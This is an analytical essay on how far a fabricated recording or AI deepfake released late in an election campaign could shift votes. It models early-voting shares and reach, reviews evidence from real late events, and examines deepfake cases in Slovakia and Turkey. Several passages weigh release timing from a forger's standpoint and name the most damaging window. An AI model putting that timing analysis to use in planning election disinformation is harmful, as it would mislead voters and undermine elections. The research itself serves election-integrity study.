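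"Random" overstates it, though, because party still made a large difference to both groups. Going from the strongest Democrats to the strongest Republicans raised the chance of a Republican vote by about 50 percentage points among low-interest late deciders and by more than 60 among the others. Brox and Giammo also cite James Campbell, who found in 2000 that seven in ten late-deciding Democrats and eight in ten late-deciding Republicans voted for their own party's candidate. Loyalty therefore explains most of these partisans' votes, but not those of the two or three in ten who defect or of late deciders who have no party.

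Oddly, low-interest late deciders in the study were less likely to vote for a party in states where it advertised more. Their estimated chance of voting Republican fell from about 80% at a low level of Republican advertising to 40% at a high level. Brox and Giammo suggest that these voters may find campaigning irritating, especially attack ads. If so, a fake that looked like campaigning might annoy them too. But the study measured how much advertising ran in a state, not what any person saw, and such a large effect on so few people may reflect something else about those states.

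Patrick Fournier and colleagues concluded in a 2004 study of Canadian voters that people who made up their minds during the campaign were less committed to parties and reacted more to campaign events and news coverage than people who had decided beforehand. This is the best evidence for the first premise, since it suggests that late votes are open to new information. But "during the campaign" covers several weeks, so the result is not specific to the final days. People persuaded by an event are also likely to say they decided on the day it happened, which builds part of the link between deciding late and reacting to events into the measure.

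Willocq (2019), reviewing studies from several countries, reports that young people tend to decide later than their elders, but Brox and Giammo did not find this difference in the United States. In the 2008 American campaign, people with little interest in politics made up their minds earlier if they lived where the campaigning was most intense. Battleground states, where a small shift could change the winner, may therefore have fewer inattentive late deciders than the national figures suggest.

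### Ballots already cast

In 2024, about 88 million of the roughly 157 million Americans who voted, or 56%, did so before election day. For 2026, the running total kept by the University of Florida's Election Lab can be used to calculate how e, the share of all votes already cast, rose during the last week. The lab's preliminary estimate of final turnout is 124.3 million (League of Women Voters, 2026).

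The early-vote count stood at 28.8 million ballots, or 23% of the eventual total, eight days before the vote (On Point Politics, *2026 Early Vote Tracker*, 2026). It reached 49.6 million, or 40%, four days before (Cameron, *Democrats leading in ballots as early voting surges to midterms record*, 2026) and 53.6 million, or 43%, by the Sunday afternoon two days before (Sellers, *An Record Number of Americans Have Already Voted. What Can We Learn?*, 2026). The true values of e were somewhat higher, because the count leaves out ballots still in the post.

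The share of votes cast early varied widely between states. Four days before the election, about 68% of the eventual vote had been cast in Texas and 66% in Georgia, but only 32% in Ohio. These estimates compare Cameron's state totals with the Senate results in ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026), allowing for minor candidates and uncounted ballots. Alabama, Mississippi and New Hampshire don't offer early voting to everyone, so almost all their votes had yet to be cast on election morning. Mississippi's Senate candidates were only dozens of votes apart in the count the next day.

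In Texas and Georgia, early voting at polling places had just ended, so e, the share of votes already cast, would barely rise again before election day. A forger who released a fake there on the Saturday would have had about as many uncast votes to influence as one who waited until Monday night.

Early voting varies as much between countries as between American states. In Germany's 2025 federal election, 37% of voters voted by post. About the same share of votes in Canada that year were cast at advance polls, and about half of Australians voted early or by post in 2022. In France, voters who cannot attend in person generally have to appoint a proxy, and Slovakia allows postal voting only from abroad, so e is close to zero in both until polling stations open. A cast ballot is not always final. Swedes who vote early can vote again at their polling station on election day, which cancels the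 first ballot, and a few American states let voters withdraw a returned ballot up to a deadline.

Early voting also changes who has yet to vote. *Map shows states with most early voters so far* (Gibbs, 2026) reported in late October that half of the early voters whose ages were known were over 65. In ABC's survey, people aged 65 or over made up 35% of all voters. In the states that record party, registered Democrats had cast 43% of early ballots and registered Republicans 32%. The votes not yet cast in those states therefore leaned more Republican than the electorate as a whole. If the target is a Republican, this raises t, the share of people reached who would have backed the target.

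People who have made up their minds vote first. One week before the 2026 vote, more than 34 million ballots were in, according to News From The States' *Early voting surges in midterm elections as millions cast their ballots* (2026). About 73% of votes were still to be cast. If the 17% of voters who decided in the final week were all in that group, they made up 23% of it. A high share of votes already cast (e) therefore protects a candidate less than it seems to. Multiplying 1 − e by a switching rate (s) estimated from a survey of all voters counts the firmness of early voters twice.

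### What early voters miss

People who vote early can't be swayed by fakes that appear afterward, but they also can't take later facts into account. The effect of voting early is hard to measure because people who choose to do so differ from those who wait. In a 2011 paper in the *Election Law Journal*, Meredith and Malhotra found a way around this problem using California's February 2008 presidential primary.

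California lets counties hold the vote entirely by post in precincts with 250 or fewer registered voters. A precinct with 245 voters and one with 255 are likely to be similar in other ways, so a jump in the results at the threshold is probably due to the method of voting. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

California's 2008 presidential primary was a good test of how early voting affects results because candidates withdrew while ballots were out. The state began sending ballots about four weeks before the vote. Fred Thompson left the Republican race on 22 January. On 30 January, six days before the primary, Rudy Giuliani also left it and John Edwards left the Democratic race. Meredith and Malhotra found that voting by post made people more likely to choose a candidate who had withdrawn by primary day, and that it changed how the remaining candidates did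 relative to one another. Some people had voted before learning something that would have changed their choice.

A fake withdrawal announced on 3 February would not have changed any votes already cast for its target, just as the real withdrawals did not. The size of the effect does not carry over to most general elections. Primary candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't fall back on party loyalty, and news about who is still in the race matters more than it does in November.

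### One fake, three release dates

The formula shows how these forces combine for a single fake released ten days, two days or twelve hours before polls close. Before any rebuttal, t, s and a have the same values as in the earlier example (0.5, 0.02 and 0.02). The values of e follow the American count in 2026, adjusted in the last row for late postal votes and early-morning voters. Reach (r) and the share of the effect that survives a rebuttal are assumptions.

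| Time of release | Already voted (e) | Reach (r) | Effect surviving rebuttal | Margin shift (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before | 0.20 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.30 points |
| Two days before | 0.43 | 0.30 | 75% | 0.38 points |
| Twelve hours before | 0.50 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.15 points |

With these numbers, releasing the fabrication two days before the election is the forger's best choice, but only by a small margin. If a third of the ten-day release's effect survived instead of a quarter, that release would do more damage. An invented private conversation that nobody can disprove might well keep that much of its effect.

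The last-minute fake is the weakest of the three. To match the two-day release, it would have to reach about 26% of the remaining voters before they voted. Many of them vote in the morning or at lunchtime, so someone who hears the recording at six in the evening may already have voted.

Election rules alone affect the result more than whether the fake is released ten days or two days before the vote. Where there is no early voting (e = 0), a fake released two days before shifts the gap by 0.68 points. In Texas, where 68% of votes are already in by then, it shifts the gap by 0.22. Even if 39% of Texas votes had been cast by the time of the ten-day release, the share reached eight days before the 2026 vote, that release would shift the gap by about the same amount, 0.23 points. So where most people vote early, the last 48 hours are no longer an especially good time to release a fake.

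## How far late events have moved votes

The calculations so far assume that a fake makes 2% of the target's supporters switch to the rival and another 2% abstain. Real late events offer a check on those rates and are easier to study than fakes because nearly everyone hears of them at a known moment, while pollsters are already interviewing. The largest events also suggest an upper limit on a fake's effect.

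### The Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, James Comey told Congress in a letter that the FBI had found more emails that seemed relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton, which he had earlier described as complete. On 6 November he wrote again to say that the emails did not justify any action against her. Two days later Clinton won the national popular vote by 2.1 points but lost Michigan by 0.2, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8. Winning all three would have made her president, so the first letter decided the election if it was still reducing her margin in those states by about 0.8 points when people voted.

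The simplest estimate compares the polls before the letter with the polls after it. Silver (2017), in *The Comey Letter Probably Cost Clinton The Election*, made this comparison using a projection that his site, FiveThirtyEight, produced by combining many polls. Clinton led nationally by 5.9 points just after midnight on 28 October and by 2.9 points a week later. In the average swing state her lead fell from 4.5 points to 1.7. Silver attributed the shift of about 3 points to the letter.

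This comparison attributes every change during the week to the letter, and it can go wrong if analysts misdate the polls. Nate Cohn made that objection in *A 2016 Review*, an article for The Upshot, the data section of the *New York Times*. His own Florida poll, which put Trump ahead by 4 points, finished the night before the letter. The newspaper published it two days after the letter, so some analysts counted it as evidence of the letter's effect, although no one interviewed could have known about the letter. A national tracking poll from the same days had Clinton ahead by only 2 points, down from 12 after the last debate. None of the sixteen national surveys that began on or after 23 October and ended before the letter had her six points ahead.

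If Clinton's lead had already shrunk to 3 points by 28 October, the Comey letter may have had no effect. Cohn admits that his evidence is thin, since few pollsters were interviewing around that date and the Florida poll may have been wrong. It showed Trump ahead by four points, and he won the state by about one.

In *The Comey effect*, Sam Wang (2016) tried to date the change in opinion. He entered each survey's result on every day that its interviews covered, then took the median for each day. He found that opinion swung 4 points toward Trump after the letter, and that about half of the swing lasted. In his first version of the graph, the swing began before the letter, because a survey that ran from 25 to 30 October counts toward 25 October too, which makes a sudden change show up early. Wang corrected for this by moving the whole graph three days later, which he called "a bit of a kludge".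 Moving it later makes sense, but if three days is too many, the corrected graph attributes to the letter a shift that had started before it.

AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2017) examined five national tracking polls, which publish new results almost daily. The polls disagreed. In one, Clinton fell steeply in late October and then recovered, while in another she gained in late October and slipped in November. On average, her lead fell from 6 points to 2, and the Comey letter came about halfway through the decline. After allowing for the delay between interviews and publication, AAPOR thought the decline could have begun on 22 or 23 October. There was no notable campaign event on either day, though news of a large rise in health insurance premiums came soon afterward.

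AAPOR then analysed all the national polls since 1 September, adjusting for changes over time and for differences in polling methods. It estimated that Clinton immediately lost about 2 points because of the letter, but that her support recovered somewhat before the vote. This estimate depends on an assumption about how her support would have changed without the letter. If the adjustment assumes a smooth trend over two months, it will attribute to the letter part of a steep decline that began five days earlier. AAPOR called the evidence that the letter tipped the race "at best mixed". NPR reported that Courtney Kennedy, who co-wrote the review, said the available data could not show whether the letter had made the decline worse or prevented a recovery.

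### Supporters who stop answering

All these estimates assume that polls taken before and after the letter reached the same mix of people. Douglas Rivers argued in *Beware the phantom swings* (2016) that they did not. Rivers was the chief scientist of YouGov, which draws its samples from a standing panel and can therefore interview the same people twice. Almost all the people it interviewed again after the letter backed the same candidate as before, and the few who had changed split about evenly. But Clinton's supporters had become 3% less likely than Trump's to take part in a survey. Three weeks earlier, after the release of a recording in which Trump boasted of groping women, his supporters had become 4% less likely than hers to take part. People seem to lose interest in talking about the election when their candidate is in trouble.

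A small difference in willingness to answer polls produces a large change in the results. If a race is tied and nobody changes their mind, but only 97 supporters of one candidate answer for every 100 supporters of the other, the poll will show the first candidate behind by 1.5 points. That is half of Silver's 3-point shift and most of AAPOR's 2-point shift. Weighting the sample by age, sex and education doesn't correct this error, because a discouraged Clinton voter can match an eager one on all three. Weighting by how people voted in the previous election, as YouGov did, removes much of it.

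*The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about the 2012 campaign. It combined ordinary polls with surveys that followed the same people over time, and found that campaign events changed who answered more than they changed how people meant to vote. *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) reports that in one of those surveys, which recruited people through the Xbox game console, fewer than 2% of respondents changed their preference in the last month, and changes in who responded accounted for two-thirds of the apparent swings.

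Rivers's evidence has its own weaknesses. He published on 1 November, four days after the letter, so he could not have caught a slower change. People who agree to a second interview may also be unusually settled in their views. On the same data, he expected Clinton to win by about as much as Obama had in 2012 (3.9 points). She won by 2.1, so his error was as large as the effect in dispute.

The Pew Research Center also questioned the same people twice, and AAPOR published the results. Of those interviewed in August or October, 1,254 said after the election that they had voted. Clinton's lead among them shrank from 6.5 points to 4.2. That 2.3-point shift includes the effects of the letter and everything else that happened between the interviews. Only 0.4% of the group switched from Clinton to Trump, and 0.3% switched from Trump to Clinton. More of Trump's gain came from people who had been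 undecided or had favored a minor candidate, though some of them may have been hiding their real choice in the first interview.

### Counties where voting had begun

Another way to measure the letter's effect is to compare places where people could vote before it with places where they could not. *Leveraging an October Surprise to Estimate Coattail Effects*, a 2025 draft paper by Kayleigh McCrary, does this with county results. It compares counties in states that opened early voting before 28 October with counties in states that opened it later or required an excuse to vote early, where almost everyone voted after the letter. McCrary measured how each group's vote changed between 2012 and 2016 and subtracted one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences. It assumes that both groups would have moved by the same amount without the letter.

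In the counties that voted later, the Democratic share fell by 2 points and the Republican share rose by 3.2, relative to the other group. This shifted the gap between the parties by 5.2 points, more than any of the poll-based estimates. The standard errors were about 1 point for each party, so the Republican gain is distinguishable from zero, but the Democratic loss only barely. Turnout did not change detectably. McCrary repeated the analysis with other pairs of elections, and with the dates of the debates and the Trump recording instead of the date of the letter. None of these tests produced the same effect.

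The estimate is still hard to believe. Let x be the shift among people who voted after the letter. Where nobody had voted yet, the whole gap moved by x. Where a share e had already voted, it moved by (1 − e)x. The difference is e times x, which McCrary estimates at 5.2 points. About four in ten Americans voted before election day in 2016, many of them after 28 October, so a quarter is a generous guess for e in the early-voting states. That makes x about 21 points. Without the letter, Clinton would have been heading for one of the most lopsided victories in modern American history, which no reputable poll showed. McCrary notes that exposure to the letter in the comparison counties makes the estimate too low, but an effect much larger still should have shown up in the polls.

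More likely, the two groups of states were moving apart for other reasons. California and Texas, the two most populous states, both opened early voting before the letter and swung about 7 points toward the Democrats between 2012 and 2016, while most of the country swung toward Trump. McCrary's tests with other dates don't rule this out, because changing the date also changes which states belong to which group. In Texas, for example, voting opened on 24 October, before the letter but after the last debate. Her measures of opinion before the vote don't support a large effect either. In the states that voted later, betting markets moved toward Clinton after the letter, and intentions to vote for her rose slightly, though not significantly.

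The paper also makes two comparisons that avoid mixing states. In six states that count early and election-day votes separately, the gap moved about 5 points further toward Trump among election-day voters than among early voters, assuming an average number of early-voting days before the letter. In North Carolina, registered Democrats' share of each day's early ballots fell by 2.3 points after the letter, compared with the same stage of 2012. Both results could reflect changes in who votes early, and when. Party registration also doesn't show how anyone voted.

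McCrary's survey data are more useful for testing the 2% assumptions. Of 10,307 people who preferred Clinton before the letter and voted on election day, 352 (3.4%) reported voting for Trump and 130 (1.3%) for a minor candidate. These figures overstate the letter's net effect, since people had other reasons to change their minds and the data leave out voters who moved from Trump to Clinton. A net switching rate of 2% would be more than half of the 3.4% who switched to Trump for any reason, so the earlier example assumed a fairly damaging fake.

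| Estimate | What it compares | Shift against Clinton | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silver | Projections on 28 October and a week later | 3 points | Counts an earlier slide as the letter's effect |
| Wang | Median poll result for each day | 4 points, about 2 lasting | Depends on a three-day correction |
| AAPOR | National polls since September, adjusted | 2 points, then recovery | Depends on the assumed trend |
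| The Upshot | Polls finished before the letter and after it | Possibly none | Few polls in the key days |
| Rivers | The same people before and after | About zero | Only four days; overestimated Clinton |
| McCrary | Counties with and without earlier voting | 5 points | States were already diverging |

The poll-based estimates are probably too high, because most polls did not correct for discouraged Clinton supporters being less likely to respond. A lasting effect of about one point seems most plausible, though anything from zero to two points is possible. An effect of one point, but not half a point, would have been enough to change the winner, so it is unclear whether the letter made Trump president.

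### Montana, Madrid and a drunk-driving arrest

The best natural comparison comes from a much smaller election, Montana's special election for the US House in May 2017. On the evening before the vote, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, attacked a *Guardian* reporter who had asked him about health care, and the police charged him with assault. The story dominated the news that night, and by morning the state's three main newspapers had withdrawn their endorsements. Most Montanans had already voted by post, and officials had received 92.5% of those ballots before the attack.

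*Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik 2020) compares how the Republican vote changed from November 2016 among election-day voters and among postal voters, using 87 precincts in the five counties that counted the two kinds of ballot separately. Gianforte lost about 3.6 points of the two-party vote among election-day voters, which moved the margin among them by about 7 points. Only 27% of the votes were cast that day, so his overall margin fell by just under 2 points, and he won by 6.1. Even if everyone had voted on election day and reacted in the same way, he would have won by about a point.

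Given the standard error, the shift among election-day voters could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. Postal voting also rose from 65% of ballots to 73% between the two elections, so the people in each group were not quite the same in both. Graham and Svolik checked 68 precincts for earlier differences in trend. In 27 of them, election-day and postal voters had already diverged by 5 points or more between 2014 and 2016, before the assault on the reporter. Restricting the analysis to the other 41 raised the estimate from 3.6 points to 4.2.

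Gianforte lost the most support in moderate precincts and hardly any in heavily Republican ones. A late scandal may therefore lose a candidate more votes in a closely divided district, where each lost vote is also most likely to change the result.

The largest shift on record followed the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, which killed 191 people three days before a general election. The conservative government, which had led in the polls, blamed the Basque separatist group ETA while evidence mounted that Islamists were responsible. The Socialists won by 5 points.

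A 2011 analysis by the economist José Montalvo compared Spaniards living abroad, who voted before the 2004 Madrid bombings, with those in Spain, who voted after them, and measured each group against earlier elections. His estimates imply that the government would have won without the bombings, and that the gap between the main parties moved by roughly ten points. Emigrants are an imperfect comparison because they may react differently to a campaign from people at home. Another analysis, which compared places by the share of people who had voted before the bombings, found only mild evidence of a shift in the same direction. Part of the change came from turnout, which rose from 69% in 2000 to 76%. A recording of a politician is unlikely to raise questions of life and death, foreign policy and government honesty all at once, as the bombings did.

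At the other extreme, a true personal scandal may have very little effect. On 2 November 2000, five days before the presidential election, a reporter revealed that police had arrested George W. Bush for drunk driving in 1976. Pew Research Center's *Slight Bush Margin Holding with Days To Go* (2000) found no meaningful difference in his support before and after the news, although 79% of voters had followed the story to some extent. The story made 11% question voting for Bush, they said, and 12% said that charges of Democratic involvement in its release made them question voting for Al Gore. In Gallup's *Most Voters Say that Bush DUI Incident Will Have No Effect* (2000), 9% of likely voters said they were less likely to choose Bush. Only 3% of Republicans said so, compared with a far higher share of Democrats, and Bush had few Democratic votes to lose.

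Bush's strategist Karl Rove thought the damage was much greater, estimating that about three million people, especially evangelical Christians, stayed at home or changed their vote (the Miller Center's *George W. Bush*). If all of them had stayed at home, Bush would have lost about 3 points. His four-point lead in the polls disappeared in the last five days, and he lost the popular vote by half a point. But the pollster John Zogby, who was the first to notice the swing to Gore, rejected the idea that the arrest had triggered it (the Washington Examiner's *Gore's Closing Surge*). Bush won the presidency anyway, so the story did not decide the election. The evidence is consistent with a loss of 0 to 3 points.

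### How quickly effects fade

Timing may explain some of the difference between the effects of the Comey letter and the Montana assault, since the letter's effect had eleven days to fade and the assault's had about one. If Wang is right that half of the letter's effect remained on election day, and effects decay at a steady rate, an event two days before the vote would keep nearly nine-tenths of its initial effect. If the effect instead halves every three days, 63% remains after two days and 8% after eleven. For a fake released in the last 48 hours, a real event's peak effect is therefore a better guide than the effect that remained on election day.

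The rate of decay is hard to measure because a poll can recover for several reasons. Voters may forget the story or hear a rebuttal, as they did when Comey cleared Clinton on 6 November. Discouraged supporters may also start answering surveys again, in which case support never actually fell. The quick loss and recovery that AAPOR described fits all of these explanations.

### Why a one-point shift stays hidden

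Polls can't detect a one-point shift in the lead, even though it could decide a very close race. In a tied race, a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 6 points on the gap between the candidates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point change, a pollster would need to interview about 157,000 people before the event and as many after it. Samples that large would reduce only random sampling error. If one candidate's supporters became 3% less willing to answer after the event, the polls would still show a false shift of more than one point.

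Comparing the final polls with the result doesn't show how far a late fake moved votes. In 2020, polls from the last two weeks missed the margin between the candidates by an average of 4.5 points nationally and 5.1 points in the states, according to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2020 Pre Election Polling Report*. Suppose a state poll puts a candidate one point ahead, a fake appears, and the candidate loses by one point. The fake may have moved the margin by one point and the poll been off by one, or the fake may have done nothing and the poll been off by two. If polling errors follow a bell curve with an average size of 5.1 points, the result is only about 1.04 times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should now give the first a 51% chance.

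Pollsters can correct for past errors, but not well enough. Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, measured how far a large academic survey had underestimated the Republican vote in each congressional district in 2020, then used those errors to correct its 2024 survey. This removed most of the error, which had averaged 16 to 18 points. The remaining error included a general 1.7-point shift in the Republican share, or 3.4 points on the gap between the parties, that was specific to 2024.

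Counted votes avoid the problem of people who won't answer surveys, but they aren't precise enough either. With the standard error Graham and Svolik report, their method would reliably detect only shifts of about 8 points or more in the gap among election-day voters. A method this imprecise tends to overestimate the effects it finds, because only large estimates count as statistically significant, so the true shift in Montana may have been smaller than 7 points.

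### From real events to fakes

Excluding Madrid, these events moved the overall gap by zero to about 4 points at their peak, and one or two points is more plausible than 4. The Montana estimate suggests that the effect on people who had yet to vote can reach about 7 points when the candidate is little known, the evidence is strong and there is no time to recover.

A fake should usually have less effect than the Comey letter. Reporters could cover the letter without checking whether it was real, and Silver describes how stories about it stretched across the front page of the *New York Times*. Editors who receive an anonymous recording have to decide whether to report it, so it may reach only the people who see it online. The target of a fake can deny all of it, while Clinton could not deny that Comey had written the letter. The letter also came from an official whom many voters trusted, and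 it revived a story they had been hearing for more than a year.

The forger's main advantage is being able to choose the content. Comey's letter contained no new accusation against Clinton, while a forger can show a candidate confessing to a crime. But voters have more reason to doubt a confession the more extreme it is.

Suppose a fake reached 30% of the remaining voters, the share assumed earlier for a release two days before the vote, and affected each of them as much as the letter affected the people it reached. If the letter moved the gap by one to two points, the fake would move it by roughly 0.3 to 0.6 points where nobody had voted early, and by less where some people had. At Montana's rate, it would move the gap by about 2 points. That would require a little-known candidate, hardly any early voting and a recording that people believed as readily as they believed the news of a real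 assault.

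## Late AI fakes in real elections

The estimate for a fake released two days before the vote relied on a guess that it would reach 30% of the people who had yet to vote. Since 2023, researchers and journalists have recorded enough election deepfakes to check that guess, although they know much more about public posts than about private messages.

### How many there are

Two separate counts each found more than 200 election deepfakes. *Surge in election-related deepfakes* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the software company Surfshark found 235 incidents in news coverage from 46 countries, 87 of them in the United States and the earliest in 2020. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific organisation, which found 215 cases in 2024 in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that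 year.

These totals are hard to reconcile, because a six-year search should find far more cases than a one-year search. Both depend on what journalists reported and on what their compilers counted as a deepfake. CIVICUS, an international alliance of civil society groups, describes the panel's cases as disinformation, but also reports that 38% of those linked to national parties and candidates were beneficial. It also cites a review of 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections, which found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, said AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms, but published few details.

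For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials who had prepared for deceptive recordings of candidates but saw relatively few. Indian consultants and influencers often made their use of AI obvious, to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. Those concerns restrain people who work under their own names, but not anonymous accounts or foreign propaganda units.

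### How many people see them

For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2025) collected 231 deepfakes posted on social media between May and December 2024, around the American presidential election. The collection included 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips. The researchers tested whether deepfakes became more common in the one, three or seven days before each of 21 campaign events.

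Deepfakes became much more common before the Democratic convention, which the researchers date to 21 August. At least 149 of the 231 deepfakes appeared on six days between 14 and 20 August, with 50 on 18 August alone. There was no significant rise before election day. Postiglione and colleagues suggest that deepfake makers may target some kinds of event more than others. A new image generator could explain the pattern at least as well. Elon Musk's company xAI gave it to paying users of X on 13 August with few limits on pictures of politicians, and most of the deepfakes in the collection are images.

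The absence of a surge before election day is only weakly reassuring. Outside that week in August, the collection contains about one deepfake every three days, so even a doubling in the last week would have been hard to detect. A single late deepfake could also be enough to affect the result.

Postiglione and colleagues found that deepfakes posted in the week before a campaign event received 34,193 likes on average, compared with 16,740 for other deepfakes. Views, shares and comments were also higher, but those differences could have been due to chance. A few very popular deepfakes dominate the averages. On 21 July, the day Biden left the race, average views reached 79.9 million. Many of the deepfakes were found through fact-checkers and news reports, which tend to cover material that is already spreading, so the figures overstate the audience of a typical deepfake.

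*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* avoids that problem because its researchers looked for fakes themselves. They gathered 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, the week of the federal election on 28 April, and ran every image through a program trained to recognise AI-generated pictures. The program flagged 5.9% of the images as deepfakes, a term the researchers use for any AI-made image, including jokes and altered logos. The share was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

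In a test on 1,220 images from the same platforms, the program correctly identified 99.2% of the real images and 77.9% of the fakes. Correcting for both kinds of error raises the overall share of fakes to about 6.6% and implies that about one in eight flagged images was real.

Deepfakes received only 0.5% of the views of posts on X, and on average each drew about one-seventeenth as many views as another image. Politically harmful deepfakes accounted for 0.1% of views, or about one in every thousand views of election images. The accounts that posted the most deepfakes generally had few followers. However, realistic fabrications that imitated news pictures, though rare, drew more views than most other kinds of deepfake, apart from harmless satire and images with no political content.

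Neither study could measure what people sent one another on WhatsApp or Telegram, or in closed groups. The Canadian study also left out Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and it covered only still images, so it would have missed the Slovak recording, the New Hampshire robocall and every fake news bulletin described below. Its view counts date from six months after the election, so they include views by people who had already voted.

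### Six late cases

Averages are a poor guide to the rare fake that spreads widely at the worst moment, so this section looks at the best-known late cases individually. The audience column gives the highest available figure for how many people each fake reached directly, including some who could not vote.

| Case | Time before the vote | Audience, at most | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
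| Turkey, May 2023 | 3 days (withdrawal) | Unknown | Target called it fake, then withdrew | Erdoğan won the runoff by 4.4 points |
| Slovakia, September 2023 | 2 days | Unknown | Quick denials | Target lost by 5.0 points |
| New Hampshire, January 2024 | 2 days | 25,000 calls | Official warning the next day | Target won by 44 points |
| Buenos Aires, May 2025 | Night before | Unknown | Denial and court order within hours | Target came third |
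| Ireland, October 2025 | About 3 days | About 30,000 views | Removal within hours | Target won by 34 points |
| Texas, October 2026 | 14 days | Over 500,000 views in a day | Denial the next day | Target won |

### Did a fake recording decide the Slovak election?

On 28 September 2023, two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election, a recording began to circulate in which two people seemed to discuss rigging the election by buying votes from the Roma minority. The voices sounded like Michal Šimečka, who led the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, a reporter for the newspaper *Denník N*. Both quickly denied it was real, but the country had already entered its 48-hour election silence. Šimečka's main rival was Robert Fico, a former prime minister who promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Fico's party, Smer, won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%,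 and he returned to office.

*The Times* asked whether this was the first election that deepfakes had swung. The technology journalist Casey Newton predicted that the same would soon happen in many more countries. The case for a decisive effect rests on the timing, the pre-election silence and, above all, the exit polls. These had put Šimečka's party ahead by a point or two on election night, so it looked to many observers as if the party had lost an election it was set to win.

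De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, reply that the exit polls were wrong. Many of Fico's supporters distrust institutions and refused to talk to pollsters, which made his party look weaker than it was. The head of one polling firm admitted a mistake.

A simpler objection to the exit-poll argument is that exit pollsters interview people who have just voted. Any vote the recording changed had already been cast by then, so the exit poll should have reflected it. A gap between the exit poll and the count can therefore show only that the poll was inaccurate, not that voters changed their minds.

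Evidence of a late change would have to come from polls taken before the recording appeared, and accounts of these differ. De Nadal and Jančárik write that Šimečka lost despite leading in the polls, though they seem to mean the exit polls. Łabuz and Nehring (2026), in *On the way to deep fake democracy?*, a review of election deepfakes in eleven countries, say that the race was tight but that most polls pointed to a Smer victory. If the parties were level before the recording, the gap moved by 5 points in two days, which is within ordinary polling error. The exit polls missed the gap by about 6 points even though respondents had voted only minutes earlier. Pollsters working before the election faced the same reluctance among Fico's supporters and also had to predict turnout.

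De Nadal and Jančárik call it "reductive" to credit Fico's victory to one recording, mainly because his promise to stop arming Ukraine already had a large audience. Pro-Russian websites had been active in Slovakia for more than a decade, and sympathy for Russia has a long history there. Before the election, only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government, and over half believed false stories about election manipulation. 69% thought that Ukrainian refugees received preferential treatment.

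These attitudes persuasively explain why Fico had a chance of winning, but they already existed on 27 September, so they can't show what happened in the next three days. They do suggest that the people likely to believe the recording were those who already thought liberals rigged elections. Most of these people were not going to vote for Šimečka, so the recording could take few votes from him among them.

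The formula gives a rough idea of how many voters the recording would have had to sway. Almost nobody had voted when it appeared, so e was close to zero. About one voter in five would have backed Šimečka's party in a contest among many parties, so t was about 0.2 if the recording reached supporters of all parties equally. Even if every voter had heard it, the earlier rates of 2% switching and 2% staying at home would have moved the gap by only 1.2 points. To account for all 5 points, more than 8% of Šimečka's supporters would have had to switch to Fico and another 8% to stay at home. It is hard to believe that so many supporters of a pro-Western liberal party would have switched to Smer.

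This calculation leaves out people who turned out for Smer because of the recording. Łabuz and Nehring think the recording's makers wanted to energise populist and far-right voters as well as discourage Šimečka's supporters. Smer finished about 148,000 votes ahead, so the recording would also have had to mobilise a very large number of voters to explain the party's lead.

A smaller effect might still have mattered, because Slovak governments depend on coalitions. Fico governed with Hlas, a party that had split from Smer, and with the nationalist Slovak National Party. Together they held 79 of the 150 seats. The nationalists had won 5.6% of the vote, just above the 5% a party needs to enter parliament on its own. With about 19,000 fewer votes, they would have won no seats, and Smer and Hlas would have had roughly 73, three short of a majority. A story about a liberal buying Roma votes could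 plausibly have won the nationalists some of those 19,000 votes. No evidence shows that it did, and late polls had already put the party near its final share.

The recording very probably did not decide which party came first. An effect on who could form a government is harder to rule out, but nobody has produced evidence of one. Łabuz and Nehring similarly found no decisive effect in any of their eleven countries, though they list Slovakia as one of two where a deepfake may have had some lesser influence.

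The Slovak case weakens the argument that most people never encounter online misinformation because they get their news from mainstream outlets. De Nadal and Jančárik point out that studies supporting this view come from a limited range of countries, few of them with as little trust in the news as Slovakia. The recording spread on Telegram channels that favored Fico, where outsiders can't easily measure its audience. Fico said nothing about it, but other politicians shared it, including, according to investigative journalists, former justice minister Štefan Harabin and former member of parliament Peter Marček. A well-known politician gives a fake an audience that an anonymous account would struggle to reach, and can claim afterwards that he thought it was genuine.

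### A fake that needed only one viewer

The other place on Łabuz and Nehring's short list is Turkey. On 11 May 2023, three days before the presidential election, Muharrem İnce withdrew after sexual material that appeared to show him circulated online. He had been the main opposition candidate in 2018 but was now running for his own small party. İnce said the material was fake. Łabuz and Nehring treat it as a deepfake, but its origin remains disputed. Opposition supporters had also been pressing him to withdraw because they feared he would split their vote.

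If the material was fake and drove İnce out of the race, the forger needed to affect only him and didn't have to persuade any voters. Reach, switching and abstention describe effects on the public, so they don't apply here. Once İnce had withdrawn, television channels carried the news to the whole country, and everyone who had planned to vote for him had to choose again. Fact-checkers couldn't help because the withdrawal was real.

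Removing a minor candidate can change the gap between the two leading candidates more than a late scandal usually does. Łabuz and Nehring put İnce's support at about 5%. If three-fifths of his supporters had gone to one of the two main candidates, one-fifth to the other and the rest to neither, the gap would have changed by 2 points, about the same as the highest plausible estimate of the Comey letter's lasting effect.

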